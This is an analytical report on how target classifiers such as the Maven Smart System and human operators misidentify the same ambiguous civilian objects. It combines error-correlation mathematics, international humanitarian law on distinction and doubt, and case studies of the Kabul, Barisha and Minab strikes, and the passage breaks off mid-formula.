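# Shared errors of target classifiers and human operators on ambiguous objects

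## What it means for a classifier and an operator to be wrong about the same object

In some weapon systems, software and a person share the work of recognizing targets. The software, called a target classifier, assigns an object in sensor data to a category such as "armed person" or "military truck". If the category is military, the system proposes the object as a target, and a human operator accepts or rejects the proposal. Part of the operator's job is to catch the classifier's mistakes, especially mistaking a civilian for a fighter or a farm truck for an army truck. How well the operator can do this depends on how often both are wrong about the same object. Separate accuracy figures for the classifier and the operator do not show how often this happens.

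The best-known system of this kind is the US military's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to have software search drone video for objects. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported a Pentagon official's count of its users in September 2026.

### From sensor image to decision

Suppose a drone films a track beside a field, where a vehicle stands half under a tree. The classifier compares the pattern of pixels with patterns derived from labelled training images and produces a label with a score, such as "military truck, 0.90". If the score exceeds a set threshold, a box appears around the vehicle on the operator's screen. This is the nomination, the classifier's proposal that an object is a target. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote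 a history of Project Maven, explains that this technique, called computer vision, amounts to picking out objects on a screen, which is simple to describe but hard to do.

A classifier's confidence score may not match the probability that it is correct. Military Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program that, according to a general speaking in 2021, was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but reported 90% confidence.

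Next the operator examines the image, perhaps along with other sensor feeds or records of the site, and accepts or rejects the nomination. This decision is the confirmation. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed its version of Maven, describes the same order of events: algorithms highlight images, intelligence analysts review them, and the software carries a strike request to the chain of command for approval. Army leaders hoped the unit as a whole would reach a thousand decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. One officer summed up his own part as "Accept. Accept. Accept." in a passage of Manson's book quoted in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026). The remark may suggest that he gave the nominations little scrutiny, but a very good classifier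 would also lead to a run of acceptances.

A misidentification occurs when the classifier nominates a civilian or civilian object as a military target, as it would if the vehicle under the tree belonged to a farmer. If the vehicle is an army truck and the classifier draws no box around it, the classifier has missed a target, an error that harms different people. A misidentification is uncaught when the operator accepts it.

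Operators can accept a wrong nomination because the nomination itself sways them. The change that the classifier's answer makes in the operator's judgement is called its influence. During the Iraq War, a Patriot air-defence battery mistook a friendly US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and recommended firing. The operator approved "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report quoted in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, and the pilot died.

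A classifier and an operator can also make the same error when the classifier has not influenced the operator. An operator who had never seen the box might still have called the farmer's vehicle an army truck, because the image misleads people as well as software. Shared difficulty is the tendency of classifier and operator, judging separately, to fail on the same kinds of object. To distinguish it from influence, a tester needs the operator-alone judgement, which is the operator's identification of the object without seeing the classifier's answer.

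### Two error rates and their overlap

Suppose a classifier wrongly nominates 3% of 10,000 civilian objects, or 300, and operators judging alone would mistake 7%, or 700, for military targets. If these errors were independent, the classifier and the operators would both be wrong about 21 objects (0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021, or about 0.2%).

The multiplication assumes statistical independence. Two errors are independent if knowing that one has occurred tells you nothing about whether the other will. Write C for an error by the classifier and O for an error by the operator. It is always true that

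P(C and O) = P(C) × P(O | C),

where P(O | C) is the operator's error rate on just those objects that the classifier got wrong. Independence is the further claim that P(O | C) equals P(O), so that the operator errs on 7% of the 300 wrong nominations just as on 7% of everything else. Nothing in the two overall rates supports that claim. The same 3% and 7% fit every row of this table:

| How the errors overlap | Wrong nominations that also deceive the operator | Share of those 300 | Share of all 10,000 objects |
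|---|---|---|---|
| No overlap | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Independent errors | 21 | 7% | 0.21% |
| One in three | 100 | 33% | 1% |
| Complete overlap | 300 | 100% | 3% |

With complete overlap, the operator adds no protection, despite being right about 93% of civilian objects. The operator's other 400 errors fall on objects that the classifier never nominates, so they do no damage in this system. This worst case is about fourteen times the figure obtained by multiplying the two error rates. The key figure is in the third column. If the nomination doesn't influence the operator, this figure equals the conditional acceptance rate, the share of wrong nominations that operators accept.

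Some of Maven's early mistakes fall near the top of the table. In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said that the first algorithms mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus. An operator with a clear view would reject such nominations at a glance. But the software once noticed something before the humans did. It quickly spotted a farmer walking across a field that US forces were about to strike, while the humans took about 40 seconds to see him. They called off the strike in time.

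However, stories like these are a biased sample. People can tell them because either the human or the machine was right, which exposed the other's mistake. When both are wrong, nobody there can notice the error.

Human and machine errors on ordinary images appear to be modestly correlated. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) relates people's accuracy on an image to the number of models that classified it correctly. If that number is read as a share from 0 to 1, the fitted line puts human accuracy at about 68% on images that no model got right and about 76% on images that all of them did. The slope is small but statistically significant, so multiplying the two error rates would understate how often a person and a model are both wrong. The size of the effect on these images is weak evidence of its size in drone footage of a battlefield.

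### What the Maven accuracy figures measure

Military Times reported in 2026, during the war with Iran, that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time and human analysts 84% of the time, and that Maven's rate drops below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. It credits these figures to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report.

Maven fails on 40% of objects and the analysts on 16%. By the arithmetic above, both would fail on 6.4% of objects if the failures were independent. From these two figures alone, the actual overlap could be anywhere from zero to 16%, and at 16% Maven would fail on every object the analysts get wrong. A list of the objects each got wrong would show the actual overlap, but the published percentages don't come with one. They also don't include a human rate for bad weather, when haze or snow might well degrade both judgements together.

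Even those limits are loose, because a system can fail to "correctly identify" an object in several ways. The 40% may include missed targets, or one military vehicle labelled as another, so it is wrong to read it as the rate at which Maven mistakes civilians for targets.

Earlier reports on Project Maven show how much a classifier's reported accuracy depends on what is counted. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the algorithm identified people, vehicles and building types with about 80% accuracy in its first combat trials, at the end of 2017. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Both can be true. If a video contains 100 vehicles and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks, it has found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its marks are wrong.

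The 84% figure for human accuracy also has a weakness, because analysts with more time, a second sensor or a different set of images might score well above or below it. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, criticises the habit of treating "human accuracy" as the result of an improvised test on some group of people.

No later head-to-head comparison seems to be public. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that Maven found more than 260 potential targets for Ukraine on one day in 2022, but that count doesn't show how many were correct. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir, the main contractor for Maven, declined to comment on Maven's performance in the Iran war.

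In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. The accompanying analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), covers early use in Somalia. These findings weaken claims that Maven has a proven benefit, but casualty records cannot isolate errors shared by classifiers and operators, because civilian deaths can also rise when commanders order more strikes or choose riskier ones.

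### Hidden people, carried tools and lookalike vehicles

Some civilian objects, such as a bus on a city street in daylight, are easy to recognise. This report calls them plain objects. An ambiguous object is a civilian one that also looks like a military target. Three kinds come up repeatedly in discussions of identification from the air.

People partly hidden by walls, foliage or shadow are one kind of ambiguous object. When only a head and shoulder are visible, neither the software nor the analyst can see whether the person is holding anything, and frightened civilians and fighters both crouch behind cover. Project Maven's early promise came partly from such scenes. Kraus recounts a raid in which an algorithm detected someone in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. That account concerns only detecting a person, which is different from establishing who the person is.

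Another group is civilians carrying tools. From a height, a shovel or a length of pipe over the shoulder may occupy the same few pixels as a rifle. The remaining group is civilian vehicles that resemble military ones, such as a canvas-covered farm lorry or a pickup with equipment on its bed. The next section explains why such objects mislead both the classifier and the operator.

A sharper picture would resolve only some of these cases. The Reiss Center on Law and Security points out that members of non-state armed groups often mix with civilians and may wear no uniform, so membership has to be inferred from other things, such as what a person does for the group. A classifier and an operator that both rely on appearance can correctly label someone "man with rifle" and still be wrong about whether he is a lawful target.

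### The legal rules on distinction, verification and doubt

The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Article 48, the rule of distinction, requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects.

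Two further provisions deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must consider that person to be one. Under Article 52(3), if it is doubtful whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it. Other non-parties include Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey. Customary law still binds all these states to the basic rule of distinction, but whether it includes the presumption is more contested. In the 2015 edition of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense denied that it did, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a commentary from West Point's law-of-war centre.

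The Department of Defense changed its position in July 2023. Commanders and other decision-makers now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack, and may set the presumption aside only if the information they have at the time indicates a military objective. A Lieber Institute commentary quotes the passage and notes that a footnote qualifies it. In its announcement, the department called the presumption a "legal duty" and pointed to a new section on feasible precautions to verify targets.

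A person who checks a target against the same outdated record used to select it will confirm the record's mistake. On the first day of the Iran war, a US missile struck a school in Minab, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. Military Times recounts that sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN the coordinates were based on outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target. If the preliminary findings hold, the error came from an outdated record rather than a misleading image.

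The presumption is weakest against confident mistakes. It protects the farmer if the operator is unsure about the vehicle under the tree. But if the operator sees an army truck, as the classifier did, the operator has no doubt to resolve in the farmer's favour, and the agreement itself looks like evidence that the vehicle is a military objective. How much weight the agreement deserves depends on how much the classifier's and operator's errors overlap. The manual also sets no threshold for applying the presumption. In another Lieber Institute commentary, a lawyer with experience of advising on targeting objected that some doubt almost always exists, and that legal advisers now have to apply the presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it.

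## Why ambiguous people, tools and vehicles mislead both

A farmer's truck may pass for an army truck because the image lacks the detail that would tell them apart, and anyone who judges from that image alone may make the same error. In other cases the detail is there, but a judge misreads the image by overlooking the detail or giving it the wrong weight. A second judge who uses the image differently may catch that mistake. An operator who looks at the same image as the classifier is therefore a good safeguard against many of the classifier's misreadings, but a poor one against errors caused by missing detail.

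### Missing information and misreading

Suppose a drone films a hundred distant figures, 30 carrying rifles and 70 carrying shovels, and nothing in the pixels separates the two groups. Calling every object a rifle misidentifies 70 civilians, and calling every object a shovel misses 30 armed people.

If p is the probability that an object is military, given everything in the image, then no judge's error rate on such images can be lower than the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is 30% here. Statisticians call this floor the Bayes error. Better training and closer attention don't lower it. A second sensor or a longer video may lower it, because p then depends on more evidence.

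A classifier and an operator who both lack the information to identify an object do not necessarily make the same mistake. An operator who always answers "shovel" would reject every wrong nomination in this example, but also every correct one. The two make the same error when both lean towards "rifle". That could happen because the classifier's developers set a low threshold to avoid missing fighters, and the operator, who has heard that fighters are in the area, also worries about missing them.

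Misreadings depend more on whether a person or a classifier is judging. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos et al., 2019) tested both on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier of the period, chose it about 22% of the time. A classifier like that might mistake a farm trailer under a camouflage-patterned sheet for a military vehicle, while an operator might see a trailer.

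Newer models are closer to people in this respect. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani et al., 2023) reports that its largest model followed shape 87% of the time. Such a classifier should make fewer texture mistakes, which operators catch easily, so a larger share of its remaining errors may also mislead people.

Some classifier errors look absurd to a person. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes an experiment in which a paper label reading "iPod" led a classifier to identify an apple as an iPod. It also describes an October 2020 sales presentation in which a military sensor company promoted an algorithm for telling military vehicles from civilian ones. In the company's video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets.

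An operator with a clear picture and a few seconds would probably reject the tree. Arthur Holland Michel, who wrote the United Nations research institute's study that the article draws on, was less confident about soldiers who see only the system's conclusion and not the evidence behind it. If the software wrongly reports that an area is probably free of civilians, they may have neither the time nor the means to find the error.

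### People behind cover

In *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, Tang and colleagues (2018) found that volunteers could still recognise objects when less than 15% of each was visible. Feed-forward classifiers, which process an image in a single pass, did much worse. Their performance recovered when the researchers added recurrent connections, which let the network process its own intermediate results again.

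This is evidence that an operator can correct some of a classifier's mistakes about partly hidden people. But the volunteers' advantage depended on time. Their recognition became much worse when another pattern replaced the picture almost immediately. An operator who looks at an image for a few seconds has much more time than that, but one who glances at a frame of moving video may not.

The volunteers' task was also easier than the operator's, because they only had to name a kind of object, and a fragment is often enough for that. A head and shoulder above a wall may be enough to identify a person, but neither human skill nor a better network can determine from them whether that person is armed. An operator or classifier that still labels the person a "fighter" is relying on an expectation about who hides behind walls in that place.

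Algorithms can also catch human errors. In the raid where an algorithm detected someone in the bushes, the visual information was present, but the human screeners misread it and missed the person. The algorithm had different weaknesses from theirs and caught the mistake.

### Tools that look like guns

For a quarter of a century, psychologists have studied how people confuse tools and guns. In *Prejudice and Perception* (2001), Payne briefly showed volunteers a Black or a White face, then a picture of a handgun or a hand tool, and asked which object they saw. With no deadline, they made few errors, but they recognised guns faster after a Black face. When Payne gave them half a second to answer, they mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face than after a White one.

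The pictures of the tools were the same in both conditions, so the face could not have removed any information from them. The face changed what the volunteers expected, and the deadline left them less time to correct that expectation. In a follow-up, *Mental control and visual illusions* (2005), people corrected most of their mistakes when Payne, Shimizu and Jacoby let them answer a second time without hurrying.

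The experiments used close, clear pictures on a screen, so they are a poor guide to how often a drone operator mistakes a shovel for a rifle. But they show that an irrelevant cue can push people towards answering "gun" when time is short. An operator who believes a village is hostile has a comparable cue before the image appears. A classifier has something similar if most of the people in its training images from such villages carried weapons.

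Software that detects guns in security-camera video also confuses them with everyday objects. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2020) reduced false alarms by training detectors specifically to distinguish pistols and knives from objects that people hold in a similar way, including phones, purses and bank cards. Training can't add information to an image, so at least some of the earlier mistakes must have been made on images that contained enough detail to tell the objects apart.

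In December 2025, a Florida middle school went into lockdown after a gun-detection service called ZeroEyes raised an alert about a student with a clarinet, the Washington Post reported. ZeroEyes employs trained staff to check detections before alerting a school, so a person had looked at the image and approved the alert. The company defended the alert as the safer choice, so the reviewer may have been unsure rather than deceived. The reviewer had also seen the software's detection, so the incident cannot show whether the clarinet would have fooled that person without it.

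### Vehicles and the Kabul strike

Some military vehicles, like fighters without uniforms, have no distinguishing marks, so a sharper image would not help identify them. Armed groups drive ordinary pickups and saloon cars, which may be the same model and colour as a civilian's. An observer has to infer a vehicle's purpose from where it goes and what people put in it.

US forces made such an inference in Kabul on 29 August 2021. Three days earlier, an attack at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans. Intelligence reports repeatedly warned that ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, described what followed in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021).

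At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, and its occupants collected a bag from a man there. The strike cell, the team that selects and attacks such targets, followed the car for about eight hours. It watched men unload bags and jugs at an office and later load the boot with items "assessed at the time to be explosives". At 4:53 p.m., a drone fired a missile at the car, which had stopped in a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

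The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and the office belonged to an aid organisation. According to the NZ Herald, the military's investigation later found that the packages were probably water canisters.

The match with the intelligence report was weaker evidence than it may have seemed, because white Corollas are common in Kabul. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more likely an attacker's car is to match than an ordinary one. If the attacker is certain to use a white Corolla and one in ten cars in the city is a white Corolla, a match multiplies the odds that a car is the attacker's by ten. If one car in 10,000 is the attacker's, a match raises the probability only to about one in a thousand. The stop at the suspect compound raised it further, by an amount that depends on how many innocent drivers also stopped there.

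The public part of the official review is a fact sheet, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021). The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. He concluded that they sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. He attributed the deaths to execution errors combined with communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

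According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said told a press briefing that the attackers at the airport had used a computer bag, so the analysts took notice when the men in the Corolla received one. Said thought the intelligence had probably been sound, and that the mistake was connecting it to that particular house and car.

Both kinds of error seem to have occurred. From above, a closed container of water can look like a closed container of explosives, so the video probably lacked the information needed to identify what was in the boot, even over eight hours. Each ambiguous act apparently strengthened the original belief. CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike* reported that the video did show a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed in real time. Missing the child was a misreading, although the figures were partly obscured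 and Said maintained that an observer would have had to be looking for them.

Said also found that nobody involved had raised a concern, according to Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* (2021). The lack of objections is weak evidence that the identification was sound, because the observers had the same video and had started from the same warning about a white Corolla.

The fact sheet on the Kabul strike attributes the mistake to people's interpretation of intelligence and of the car's movements, and mentions no classifier. The strike is therefore evidence of human error, but it can't show that a classifier and an operator failed together. If a classifier had identified the Corolla as a target, though, these observers probably wouldn't have rejected it, since they reached the same wrong conclusion themselves.

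The Pentagon classified the full report, so outsiders cannot check how Said weighed the evidence. The Just Security article criticised the secrecy and the choice of an Air Force general to investigate a drone strike. Said cautioned against drawing wider conclusions from a "very unique" strike carried out under extreme time pressure. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* argued that his account raised doubts about the methods of the whole drone programme. His caution is reasonable about how often such mistakes happen, but the visual problem is not unique to this strike, because closed containers look alike from the air however much time operators have.

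### A correct detection in Barisha

A classifier can also contribute to a misidentification when its detection is correct. On 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance focused on the compound. Shabibi, drawing on Manson's book, writes that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed and the ground commander then called in an attack on it.

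Helicopter fire killed two men in the van, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off the right hand of a third, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. Barakat says they were farm labourers driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm and said the men were combatants who had ignored warning shots.

The military's confidential 2020 assessment offers limited support for that conclusion. NPR sued for a redacted copy. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties in Baghdadi* (2023) reported that troops had watched the van drive 165 metres towards them without trying to ward it off. An aircraft then fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

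After the first hit, a pilot interpreted apparent secondary explosions as a sign of weapons on board, but the assessment could not establish what the explosions were. An analyst recommended a short top-secret annex setting out any intelligence that the men were combatants. Central Command later told NPR that it had no record of anyone producing one.

The military opened a second review, which it said would settle the men's status, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians in its 2019 Baghdadi* (2024). Shabibi writes that the Pentagon never released the results.

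If the reported sequence is correct, Maven correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that it classified the van as hostile. People made that judgement from the van's approach and its failure to stop. If the occupants were civilians, as Barakat and the victims' relatives maintain, people misidentified the van, and Barisha is not an example of a classifier and an operator making the same mistake.

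Better detection has a drawback. Nobody could have misjudged the van's occupants at that moment if the van had gone unnoticed. A detector that finds more vehicles gives operators more chances to stop a strike on civilians, but also more ambiguous vehicles to misjudge. Which effect is larger depends on how well the operators judge the additional vehicles, which a count of correct detections doesn't measure.

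### Mistakes inherited from training labels

Besides being misled by the same images as people, a classifier can learn people's mistakes during training. Developers show it thousands of images that people have labelled, and a training program adjusts it until its answers closely match the labels. If a labeller has marked a shovel as a rifle, the program counts "shovel" as an error.

The pattern of the labelling errors matters more than their number. Suppose 1,000 training images show people carrying shovels, and labellers wrongly mark 100 of the shovels as rifles. If the errors are scattered at random, every view of a shovel still has mostly correct labels, and a classifier can often learn to disregard the exceptions. If the mislabelled images are instead the only ones in which the shovel points forward at hip height, the classifier has no correct example of that view and learns to label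 it a rifle. An operator with the same visual habits as the labellers would then accept the classifier's nominations of people holding shovels that way.

A test that uses labels from the same people would hide the problem. If the classifier identifies the forward-pointing shovel as a rifle, and the shovel is also labelled a rifle in the answer key, the tester records a correct identification. Reported accuracy may even rise as the classifier gets better at reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

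Wrong labels are common even in standard collections of everyday pictures and text. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to pick out suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then asked people to check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and at least 6% in the validation set of ImageNet, the best-known image collection.

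This method finds only mistakes that other people can recognise. If every checker takes a shovel for a rifle, the wrong label stays, so the estimates probably leave out many of the errors that matter most here. Identifying those errors requires information from outside the image, for example from someone who staged the scene and knows what each person was carrying.

Errors inherited from human labellers are a plausible cause of the mistakes that military classifiers share with their operators, but how much they contribute is unknown. Shabibi writes that developers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. If labellers had only that footage to go by, they faced the same partly hidden people and indistinct objects as the operators who later used the system. No public audit appears to compare Maven's training labels with what was really on the ground.

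### The shared record in Minab

Operators and software may also rely on the same outdated record, as they appear to have done before the 28 February 2026 strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Minab.

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Indian Express, summarising a Bloomberg reconstruction of the Pentagon's investigation, reports that satellite images had shown changes for almost a decade, including walls and separate entrances that divided the school from the base, a playground and sports markings. An analyst noticed some of the changes in 2019 but entered them in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, which cites a Los Angeles Times report.

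The outdated entry then went into Maven, which helped planners combine intelligence and rank targets. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target, and confidence in its military status remained high throughout. Five reviews provide hardly more protection than one if they all rely on the same database entry. If each review instead had an independent one-in-two chance of catching the mistake, the mistake would survive all five only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

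Accounts of AI's part in the strike conflict:

- Pentagon investigators found that "over-reliance on artificial intelligence" contributed, alongside flawed intelligence and outdated imagery, according to Bloomberg reporting carried in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Bloomberg also found that some military personnel had expected Maven to detect inconsistent or outdated intelligence.
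- Palantir, which makes the software, denies responsibility for the underlying data or for finding defects in it. It says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.
- Former military officials and other sources blamed people in Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They thought the compound had probably come from a target list that the US had compiled over decades, and that software comparing old and new satellite images might have prevented the strike.

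These accounts agree that the record was out of date, but not on whether people would have checked it more carefully without the software or with more time. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and planners had only days to assess them. The speed that software made possible may have weakened human checking, even if the software introduced no errors itself.

The Pentagon had not published its investigation by mid-October 2026. An official said it was still in progress, while others told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. Until the report is published, the details rest mainly on anonymous sources.

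None of these accounts reports that a target classifier labelled an image of the school as military, so Minab is a shared-record failure, not a proven classifier error. The playground would have made the school fairly easy to recognise in a current, detailed image, and an operator judging from that image alone might well have identified it correctly. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery used was seven years old. If the changes went back almost a decade, a reviewer who did not already believe the database might have seen some of them even in that imagery.

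## Calculating how many misidentifications get past the operator

When the same kinds of object are difficult for both a classifier and an operator, the two are wrong together more often than expected from their average error rates. A tester can calculate how much more often by sorting objects into classes and estimating both error rates for each class. Reliability engineers developed the method for computer programs in the 1980s and later applied it to people who work with machines.

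### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier and an operator each judge 10,000 civilian objects. Of these, 9,000 are plain, such as buses on a city street, and 1,000 are ambiguous, such as canvas-covered farm lorries. The classifier wrongly nominates 1% of the plain objects and 20% of the ambiguous ones. The operator, judging alone, mistakes 2% of the plain objects and 50% of the ambiguous ones for military targets.

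We assume for now that the nomination doesn't influence the operator, and that the classifier and operator err independently within each class of object. Operators then accept 2% of the 90 wrong nominations of plain objects and half of the 200 wrong nominations of ambiguous ones.

| | Plain objects | Ambiguous objects | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
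| Classifier's wrong nominations | 90 (1%) | 200 (20%) | 290 (2.9%) |
| Errors by operators judging alone | 180 (2%) | 500 (50%) | 680 (6.8%) |
| Uncaught misidentifications | 1.8 (0.02%) | 100 (10%) | 101.8 (1.02%) |

The class-by-class calculation gives about 102 uncaught misidentifications, five times the estimate of about 20 from multiplying the two overall error rates, 2.9% and 6.8%.

The operators catch 98% of the wrong nominations of plain objects but only half of those of ambiguous objects. The share of ambiguous objects therefore rises from 69% of the classifier's wrong nominations to 98% of the wrong nominations that operators accept. Almost all the civilians still in danger after the check are people whose vehicles, tools or surroundings make them look military.

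### The covariance formula

Let x stand for a class of object and q(x) for the share of civilian objects that belong to it. Let p_M(x) be the probability that the classifier, or machine, wrongly nominates an object of class x, and p_H(x) the probability that a human operator judging alone takes such an object for a military target. If the two err independently within the class, they are both wrong about a share p_M(x)p_H(x) of its objects. The joint error rate J is the average of these products, weighted by the size of each class:

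J = Σ q(x) p_M(x) p_H(x).

To compare this with the product of the two average error rates, call those averages m and h, and write each class's rate as the average plus a deviation: p_M(x) = m + a(x) and p_H(x) = h + b(x). Multiplying out gives

p_M(x) p_H(x) = mh + m·b(x) + h·a(x) + a(x)b(x).

Deviations from an average themselves average zero, so the two middle terms disappear when we average over all the objects. That leaves

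J = mh + average of a(x)b(x) = mh + cov(p_M, p_H).

The last term is the covariance of the two error rates. It is positive if the classifier and the operator tend to do worse than usual on the same classes, and negative if one tends to do worse on classes where the other does better.

In the example, both error rates are below their averages for plain objects, by 0.019 and 0.048, and above them for ambiguous objects, by 0.171 and 0.432. The covariance is therefore 0.9 × 0.019 × 0.048 + 0.1 × 0.171 × 0.432, or about 0.0082, which is 82 objects in 10,000. Adding the 20 expected under independence gives 102 misidentifications that get past the operator.

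When errors are rare, the product mh is tiny, so even a small covariance can make up most of the joint error rate. In the example, the correlation between the classifier's errors and the operator's is only about 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1, and error consistency (kappa), which measures agreement corrected for chance, is about 0.18. A reader of a test report might find either number reassuring, although five times as many errors get through as would if the errors were independent.

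### Programs that failed together

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable with N-version programming, in which several teams separately write the same program and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a related method for its slats and flaps. Two separately written programs ran side by side, and the system disconnected if their results differed too much. Estimates of the benefit usually relied on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

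*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar echoes whether an object was a threat and an interceptor should be launched. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. The researchers then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of another program that had already run on several million.

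Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their separate failure rates if the failures were independent. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

For example, one shared mistake arose when the programs checked whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by measuring the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if the points are in line. More than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees, though they had worked separately. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on tests where the first failed too.

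Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result might not extend to other programs. Most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

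About half of the faults in the experiment affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests may remove a programmer's individual slips more easily than mistakes that many people make. Developers of target classifiers may likewise correct the obvious mistakes, such as a tree marked as a truck, and leave those that also fool people.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained mathematically why programs written separately don't necessarily fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers and defined the difficulty of an input x, θ(x), as the share whose programs would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of θ(x).

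Programs picked this way fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, because only then is the variance zero. If some inputs are harder than others, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicate.

The variance appears because both programs come from the same population and so have the same pattern of difficulty, which need not be true of a classifier and an operator. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. An input that is hard for one method may be easy for another, so a covariance replaces the variance. Because a covariance can be negative, they found that two such programs could in theory fail together less often than programs that fail independently.

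In the 10,000-object example, if the operators still erred on 6.8% of objects overall, but on 7.5% of plain objects and only 0.5% of ambiguous ones, they would accept about eight wrong nominations instead of 102. This pattern is implausible for operators who look at the same image as the classifier, because people and software both have trouble with objects that look military.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) judged the assumption of independence untenable and noted that the actual dependence in a given system is hard to assess. The same problem has since arisen with programs written by language models, and *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes a way to test whether separately generated solutions fail together.

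### A machine and a human reader

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies this reasoning to a person working with a machine, using breast cancer screening as the example. Software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The paper analyses missed cancers, not false alarms.

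They began with a model in which the software and the reader search the image separately. It gives the covariance formula for the chance that both miss a cancer. But they doubted that readers would remain unaffected by the software's marks, so they built a more general model. It has two failure rates for the reader in each class of case: one for when the software has marked the cancer, and one for when it has missed it. If t is the difference between the two, the failure rate for the class is

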